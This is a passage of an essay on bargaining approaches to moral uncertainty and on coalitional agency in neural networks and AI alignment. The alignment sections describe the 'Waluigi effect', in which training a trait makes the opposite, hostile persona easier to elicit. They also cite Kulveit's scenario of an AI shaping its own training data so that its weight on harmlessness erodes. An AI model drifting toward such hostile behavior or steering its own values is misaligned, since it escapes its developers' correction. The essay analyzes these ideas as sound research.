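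Setting each theory's disagreement value at its worst available option causes a different problem, because adding an option that nobody would fund can change the decision. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker is undecided between utilitarianism for all sentient creatures and utilitarianism for humans only. On these theories, respectively, cash transfers are worth 10 and 10, leaflets promoting veganism 20 and 0, and controlling a disease 15 and 9. With equal credences, disease control wins, with gains of 5 and 9 over the disagreement values. Then someone applies for money to perform cruel experiments on rats, worth −50 and 0. The all-species theory's disagreement value falls from 10 to −50, so cash transfers now win, with a product of 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585 for disease control.

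Expected choiceworthiness has the same problem if we scale each theory's values to run from 0 to 1 over the available options. In both cases, we can solve it by ignoring options that are worse on one theory and no better on the other.

Kaczmarek and colleagues develop a proposal from Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) that treats credences as property. In their "moral marketplace", the health delegate owns $60 of Ruth's money and the climate delegate owns $40. If they can't agree, each spends her share on her own cause, so the 60–40 split is the default. The delegates depart from it only when both gain.

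For example, a donor might be equally torn between a theory on which creating more happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If she gave half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so delegates representing the theories agree to spend everything on nets instead. The weakness of the proposal is that it assumes credences should work like property rights. Someone who doubts that the donor should split her money between the theories has little reason to accept that split as the default for bargaining.

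### Splitting theories and making threats

Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the weighted Nash solution. If Ruth splits her 60% credence in the health theory equally between two copies, the Nash product contains that theory's gain to the power 0.3 twice, which equals its gain to the power 0.6. In a parliament, the same 60 delegates would sit in two groups.

The moral marketplace lacks this protection when there are gains to share, because Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash product. If a delegate for health and one other delegate divide a gain of 12, they get 6 each. If two copies of the health theory send separate delegates, and each counts the whole gain g for health, the product becomes g × g × (12 − g), which is largest when health gets 8. Weighting the product by credence would remove this effect.

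Proportional-chances voting also allows threats. Suppose the climate delegates can vote for a project that, by their theory, does as much good as spending $99 on climate but, by the health theory, does as much harm as spending $100 on health does good. If they vote for it, the health delegates can expect only 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, while the climate delegates can expect 0.4 × 99 = 39.6. If the two sides instead make a deal and split the gains over that outcome equally, climate gets about $60 of Ruth's money instead of $40.

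Since the delegates are imaginary, we can forbid them to make threats. Newberry and Ord suggest a similar fix for delegates who misrepresent their preferences. The moral marketplace rules out threats by defining the disagreement point as the outcome in which each delegate spends her share as her theory recommends. But the climate theory might actually rank first a project that the health delegates dread, and the rule would then allow that project to weaken the health delegates' bargaining position.

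### One decision or many

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman, Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She finds utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible.

| Plan | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
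| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny's theories bargain over each choice separately, she tosses a coin both times, and the expected value is zero on each theory. If they bargain over both choices together, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, a combination worth 9 on each theory. Alice and Bob also did better with one large bargain, but they could see which decisions it covered. Jenny would have to plan her whole life to be sure she had left no decision out.

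Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to bring to the parliament. They admit that if the parliament takes decisions one at a time, its choices can form a cycle, like those of the housemates who voted on mugs. Expected choiceworthiness avoids these problems if the exchange rate between theories is fixed and the theories treat the choices as separable.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that Jenny's options are the plans she can decide on now. She can easily consider all four plans in the table, but not every plan for the rest of her life. This limits her options in a principled way, but it makes the right choice depend on how well she can plan. The answer also doesn't help if she learns about the donation only after making the first choice.

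### Tossing a coin for the whole sum

Because value is linear in money under each of Ruth's theories, the Nash solution ranks splitting her $100 equally with tossing a weighted coin that gives health everything with 60% probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin. If thousands of donors tossed coins, their total donations would split close to 60–40, but that would solve a coordination problem among donors without addressing Ruth's own uncertainty.

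Lotteries seem worse when the options are indivisible. Suppose someone can save two people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man in front of it, and has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push him. The moral marketplace can give each delegate a lottery ticket, leaving a 10% chance that the man dies. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper's alternative is to let the delegates bargain as if there will be a lottery, then take the action the lottery would be most likely to select, which here means not pushing him. The drawback is that when the delegates can't find a compromise, the less credible theory has no influence on the decision.

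### Verdicts and a practical tool

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, because of how it treats lotteries and because it depends on how we group decisions. They thought the best reason to disagree was that bargaining resists fanaticism. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a milder judgment from the version published in 2024, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

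*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) introduces software from the research organization Rethink Priorities that donors can use to compare the methods. Users give delegates to worldviews, which include attitudes to risk as well as moral theories. According to *Navigating donation dilemmas*, the tool scores a charitable project on each worldview by multiplying the size of its effects, the share of them that promotes a given value and the importance of that value to the worldview. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* describes ways to turn these scores into a decision, including voting, bargaining and following one's favorite theory. Users can therefore check whether an allocation changes with the method, but the scores depend on uncertain estimates. Rethink Priorities presents its worked examples as a proof of concept and does not endorse some of the key settings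 in its model of spending on movement building.

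## Coalitional agency, neural networks and AI alignment

We can't simply forbid the real parts of an agent to lie or make threats, as we can with the imaginary delegates in a moral parliament. In 2025, Ngo outlined a theory of coalitional agency that is meant to explain how such parts could still form one agent.

### One theory for every scale

Ngo thinks that a person's conflicting motives, a company's departments and a country's factions interact in similar ways. He therefore wants a scale-free theory, one that holds for a group as well as for its members. He proposes that an agent is a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, and that each subagent is itself a smaller coalition.

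Ngo draws on two existing theories and considers both incomplete. Expected utility theory keeps beliefs and goals separate, but an agent that learns a new concept may revise both. Active inference, from neuroscience, treats both as predictions. If Ruth's brain predicts that her hand is holding a cup and the hand is empty, her brain can revise the prediction or move the hand. In this theory, a goal is a prediction so rigid that acting on the world is easier than giving it up. But active inference does not describe how the goals inside one agent bargain with or threaten each other. Ngo considers this a serious gap, because the main obstacle to a goal is often another goal.

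Ngo rejects weighted sums of utilities partly because they can give one member all the cakes, and partly because members can lie about their utilities or abandon the deal. He concludes that members should look for a procedure that each of them does best by following honestly. His example is the rule that one person cuts and the other chooses. If Alice divides a garden and Bob chooses a part, neither has to report their utilities, and Alice can guarantee herself half the garden's value, as she judges it, by making two parts she likes equally.

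Even this procedure sometimes rewards strategy. If Alice values the sunny side at 80 and the shady side at 20, and knows that Bob values them equally, she can add a narrow strip of the sunny side to the shady part. Bob will take that part, and she will keep almost 80.

Unlike a contract about outcomes, a procedure also covers decisions nobody foresaw. The subagents could each take one kind of decision, vote, or let one of them choose whom to delegate to. Ngo suggests that they bargain over which of these procedures to adopt.

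### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo also sketches a particular procedure, with a different institution for predictions, plans and values.

Subagents would make predictions by trading in a market, where exaggerating their confidence costs them money. The usual alternative, averaging their forecasts and giving more weight to the confident ones, lets a subagent gain influence by exaggerating. Traders can also specialize, and they profit from correcting prices that contradict each other.

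Plans need a different mechanism, because a plan usually works only if one subagent controls all of it. A trader can profit from predicting a single detail of Ruth's morning run, but a subagent that wants the run to happen needs control of her alarm, her legs and her schedule. Ngo therefore proposes an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and receive its reward. Suppose one subagent expects a reward of 6 from running and another expects 4 from sleeping. The first can win by bidding slightly more than 4. If the second subagent bid 7 to prevent the run, it would pay 7 for a reward of 4 and have less to bid the next morning.

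The size of a reward depends on what the agent values, and no later event shows which values were correct, so markets can't settle disagreements about values. Ngo suggests voting instead, and favors the proportional-chances voting that Newberry and Ord recommend for moral parliaments. This method gives each option a probability, which the agent can compare with the predicted results of a plan. But he acknowledges that it rewards threats when members can bargain, so it does not fully meet his standard.

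Ngo's central conjecture is that expected-utility maximizers who bargained ideally over decision procedures would, in many cases, converge on something like this one. We could then call the market's prices the coalition's beliefs and the results of the votes the coalition's goals. He has not proved the conjecture and describes the work as tentative. To support it, he cites Critch's theorem that members with different beliefs should bet their influence on their predictions. The theorem supports betting, but under it members who predict well also gain more control over values, which Ngo's sketch leaves to a separate vote. It also doesn't explain why members would choose the auction or the vote.

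Ngo's earlier post *Coalitional agency* assumes that subagents have situational awareness, meaning that they know something about what they are and about their situation. He admits that this is speculative, but says it is hard to describe people's inner conflicts without it. Ngo now supervises other researchers on related projects. One treats a person's past, present and future selves as players whose interests partly conflict, much as Ainslie does, and another uses models of evolution at several levels to study circuits in neural networks.

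### Kulveit's requirements

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls for a similar theory of agents made of agents. He counts a group as an agent if we can usefully predict what it does by crediting it with beliefs and goals. This works for many companies but not for a random crowd. He sets three requirements:

- The theory must describe groups and members with the same kind of mathematical object. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent.
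- It must be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between a group and its members, or a group that gains agency at their expense.
- Its objects must represent goals and beliefs, and not only the actions that are available.

Ngo's procedure meets the first requirement only if his conjecture or something like it is true. Otherwise the coalition's members have beliefs and goals, but the coalition itself does not.

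A reviewer of Kulveit's post offered a simple model of when a group has intentions. In this model, a choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and some utility function over outcomes would make it the single best choice. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. Tossing can be best for Alice if she wants to avoid matching Bob and expects him to anticipate any definite choice she makes. The same can apply to Bob. But no utility function over the final results makes two tosses the single best joint choice, because the average of several results can't exceed the best of them. So Alice and Bob can each have an intention even if they have none as a group.

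### Whether a coalition would last

One critic of Ngo argues that a bargaining coalition is unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and let that leader decide everything. The coalition would then become an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Ngo replies that picking a leader at random is far from the Pareto frontier. For example, a random leader would take Ruth and Sam to Cardiff or Amsterdam, which is worth 0.5 to each on average. A two-thirds chance of Bangkok and a one-third chance of Amsterdam is also worth 0.5 to Ruth, but 0.6 to Sam.

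This answers the objection only for leaders who serve themselves. The members could instead appoint a leader who maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, which would put them on the frontier. Ngo has to answer that proposal with his argument that the members can't trust the leader to keep counting everyone's utility.

The critic also doubts that all capable agents are coalitions. A simple chess program searches through possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula, and none of its parts negotiate with each other. Even real coalitions can become so integrated that their members no longer matter individually. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, but it behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish.

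Ngo accepts that dividing an agent into subagents eventually ends at parts with tasks as narrow as picking up a cup. He also expects coalitions and ideal maximizers to behave alike once an agent plans well enough to account for everything. He thinks that before that point, an agent benefits from subagents that can object to a clever plan from experience, even when they can't find the flaw in it. The dispute is therefore largely about agents of intermediate ability, and only comparing working designs could settle it.

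Another commenter argues that an agent doesn't need to contain a coalition, because a single agent could choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse. The two arrangements might produce identical behavior, but they differ in who can end them. If Ruth listens to Sam but makes every decision herself, she can stop listening at any time, whereas she can't ignore him if some decisions require his consent.

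### Agents as probability distributions

Lee and colleagues, including Ngo, modeled part of this picture mathematically. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the probabilities represent both what the agent expects and what it favors. Agent i's welfare from an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to that outcome. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to assign high log probabilities to the training text.

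The composite agent is the logarithmic pool of its members, which fits how many neural networks produce their outputs. A language model gives each possible next word a score, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to get probabilities. If each score is a sum of contributions from several parts, exponentiating turns the sum into a product, so the output is a logarithmic pool of distributions for the parts. The pool is also a distribution, so the model meets Kulveit's first requirement.

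A member strictly benefits from joining if

E_P[log Pᵢ] > E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

The left side is an agent's average welfare when outcomes follow the pool P, and the right side is its average welfare when they follow its own distribution. In the following case, two agents with equal weights both benefit.

| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9794 | 0.6 |
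| B | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | 0.0103 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | 0.0103 | 0.2 |

The first agent's average welfare alone is 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3999 log 0.3999 + 0.0001 log 0.0001 ≈ −0.674. Under the logarithmic pool, it rises to 0.9794 log 0.6 + 0.0103 log 0.3999 + 0.0103 log 0.0001 ≈ −0.605. By symmetry, the second agent gains the same amount. Each agent nearly rules out the other's second choice, so the pool puts almost all the probability on the outcome they both like best. Under the linear pool, outcome C has a probability of 0.2, and the first agent's welfare falls to about −2.33.

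Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make some members better off and none worse off. For two members with weights β₁ and β₂, the weighted sum of their gains is

−β₁β₂[D(P₁‖P₂) + D(P₂‖P₁)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This sum is negative unless the members are identical, so at least one of them must lose. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to choosing a dictator at random, which can be very bad for members whose wishes conflict with the dictator's.

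With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool fails too. An agent that gives rain more than a 50% chance gains only if the pool gives it a higher chance, and an agent that gives it less than 50% gains only if the pool gives it a lower one. But the pool's probability lies between the two agents' probabilities. If both agents are on the same side of 50%, the one further from 50% loses, and if they are on opposite sides, both lose.

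With three or more outcomes, some groups can benefit every member, as in the table, but others can't. If one agent's probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the other's are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), any pool that gives both some weight reduces the probability of each agent's favorite outcome and leaves both worse off.

The first agent in the table would do even better than it does in the pool if outcome A were certain, since its welfare would then be log 0.6 ≈ −0.511. It could get this without a partner if it controlled the outcome. The condition compares joining the pool with sampling outcomes at random from the agent's own distribution. This is a natural comparison for a language model that samples its words, but a less useful test of whether a strategic subagent would join a coalition. The pool's members can't lie, threaten each other or bargain over their weights, so the model of pooling leaves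 out most of what Ngo wanted active inference to include.

Lee and colleagues prove that, in this model, an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. They also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct members, from two up. So, as with veto committees, we can't work out an agent's members from its behavior alone.

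### Opposed personas

Lee and colleagues use the model to analyze the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of the video game hero Luigi. The term refers to reports that after developers train a language model to have a trait such as helpfulness, users can find it easier to bring out the opposite behavior.

Suppose a model's replies are either kind or hostile, and its output is a logarithmic pool of three personas. Luigi puts the odds of a kind reply at 4 to 1, Waluigi puts them at 1 to 4, and a neutral persona puts them at 1 to 1. The pooled odds of a kind reply are 4 to the power *d*, where *d* is Luigi's weight minus Waluigi's.

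| Weights | Luigi | Waluigi | Neutral | Chance of a kind reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% |
| More Luigi, same behavior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 60% |
| More Luigi, less Waluigi | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 67% |

If training raises Luigi's weight but the overall behavior has to stay the same, Waluigi's weight must rise to cancel the change. The theorem generalizes this. Two personas are opposed if outcomes with relatively high log probabilities under one tend to have relatively low log probabilities under the other. Raising Luigi's weight by δ would, by itself, shift the pool's log probabilities by about δ times the standard deviation of Luigi's log probabilities. If the permitted change in the pool is smaller than that, either an opposed persona must gain weight or a persona that agrees with Luigi must lose some, to offset part of the shift.

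Lee and colleagues also state a stronger version, in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and no other persona, even a neutral one, loses weight. They conclude that Waluigi must gain weight. But the weights must add up to one, so if Luigi gains weight and no other persona loses any, Waluigi must lose some. The assumptions therefore can't all hold when the permitted change is that small. The conclusion is correct if neutral personas can lose weight, as in the second row of the table.

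The theorem also depends heavily on the limit on change. Developers often penalize a model for moving far from its earlier behavior, to preserve its abilities, but the training is meant to change how the model behaves. If they allow enough change, weight can move directly from Waluigi to Luigi.

Lee and colleagues caution that the components in their model need not be interpretable to people or correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a real network. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are only informal names for components of a probability model.

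### Conversations inside reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) present more direct evidence about several perspectives in one network. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four conventional ones. Another language model then read each reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and counted signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective and disagreements.

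After adjusting for the length of the traces, Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its conventional counterpart to ask and answer a question, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of these behaviors on harder problems. In one chemistry trace, the judging model identified five perspectives, including a skeptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions.

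The judging model was tested on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. This shows that the judge can separate real speakers, but not that a reasoning trace has separate speakers in the same sense.

Kim and colleagues then intervened on a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversational text. They strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

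| Change to the surprise pattern | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results and set intermediate goals more often. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns helped about four percentage points more than strengthening randomly chosen nonconversational ones, so the gain was not just a result of disturbing the network. But that difference is much smaller than the effect of the surprise pattern, so most of the improvement may come from something more specific than conversation, such as a habit of stopping to reconsider.

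In another experiment, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its output more often included questions to itself and disagreements with itself. Models that first learned from written dialogues improved faster than models that first learned from monologues about the same problems, reaching accuracies of about 38% and 28% after 40 steps. In a second model family, the accuracies after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. However, in the first family, a model without either preparation eventually caught up with the one that had learned from dialogues.

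*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay by two of the researchers and a third author, goes further and claims that conversational structure "causally accounts" for reasoning models' accuracy advantage on hard tasks. But the interventions used much smaller models, mainly on arithmetic puzzles. They support the narrower conclusion that encouraging conversational reasoning can help a small model solve such problems. The evidence that conversation explains the advantage of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B is a statistical analysis of their traces.

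### Whether the voices have goals

A subagent needs its own preferences, but a voice in a trace can disagree without having any. Someone who writes "Wait, that can't be right" while checking a sum need not contain a second agent. Training also gave the voices no reason to develop conflicting interests, since it rewarded only the correctness and formatting of the final answer. At most, the voices resemble Alice and Bob when both just want a good forecast.

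Kim and colleagues report that strengthening the surprise pattern activated a wider range of internal features related to personality and expertise, including ones for informal expressions of confusion and references to emotional themes. These features are evidence that the model draws on varied styles and knowledge, but not that it has varied goals.

Language models could also produce these traces by playing a single character. On this account, a model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, and later training makes it consistently play one of them, a helpful assistant. The dialogue in a trace would then be that assistant thinking aloud, as a person might argue with herself. The network could still be complex, because one character's behavior can depend on many mechanisms. This account differs from the Luigi model, in which several personas contribute to every word.

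The accounts imply different results from interventions. If voices are subagents, researchers should be able to find components that favor the same kinds of results across many tasks and work against each other when their aims conflict. Weakening one should give the others more influence. If the model plays one character, changing that character's goals should change all the voices together. The experiments on traces did not test either prediction. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the traces are a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion.

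### Claims about alignment

The most specific claim for AI alignment is Lee and colleagues' proof that, for a small and limited change to a model, developers can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more by bringing out a hostile persona and then suppressing it than by only strengthening a good one. Roughly, once the hostile persona is a separate component, developers can push against it directly. The theorem covers only the final reduction, not what the hostile persona might do in the meantime. Lee and colleagues did not test the method on a trained model, and the proof does not show that developers could find the right component in one.

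A broader claim is that an AI system's goals may stay stable only if its parts can settle their conflicts. Kulveit imagines a system that helps prepare the data for its own further training, with one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. If the helpfulness part had more influence over that data, the next version of the system might give less weight to avoiding harm. He hopes a theory of hierarchical agency would help developers specify a fair process by which values could change. Ngo had already argued that increasingly intelligent AI systems would make their goals more systematic until they maximized something simple, and his earlier post on coalitions presents the coalitional view as an alternative.

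Lee and colleagues prove that if a distribution can be divided into members who all strictly benefit, so can every distribution close enough to it. But the members may have to change slightly as the distribution does, and training can move a model much further than the theorem covers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system's goals would survive training. Kulveit and Ngo offer their claims as reasons for research, without experiments to support them.

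The product rule could also help an AI system serve many people. Suppose two groups of users rate three ways an assistant could answer a sensitive question.

| Style | First group | Second group | Sum | Product | Product after adding 10 to the second group's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 110 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| Gentle | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 18 |

Maximizing the sum selects the blunt style, which the second group dislikes, while maximizing the product selects the balanced style. But if 10 is added to every rating from the second group, maximizing the product also selects the blunt style, so developers would need to know what rating counts as zero.

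Developers can't determine the zero point of a person's utilities from the choice data they usually collect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard model for learning preferences from choices, in which the probability that someone picks an option c is proportional to exp(β·U(c)). Here U is the person's utility function and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. Adding 10 to all of someone's utilities multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the predicted choices stay the same. Developers would have to set the zero some other way, for instance as the person's utility when the assistant doesn't answer. Results on fair division show how the product rule treats people once their utilities and zero points are known, but they aren't evidence about how a model trained on estimated utilities would behave.

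Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally to training AI systems on combined preferences. People can misreport what they want, and a combined score may not reflect their welfare or what they would accept as legitimate. They propose that the people affected should agree on norms for each role an AI system fills, such as general-purpose assistant. Evans and colleagues similarly recommend institutions in which AI systems have defined roles and check one another, as judges and attorneys do in court. People who disagree about the norms would still have to negotiate them, and the result would depend partly on what happens if they fail to agree.
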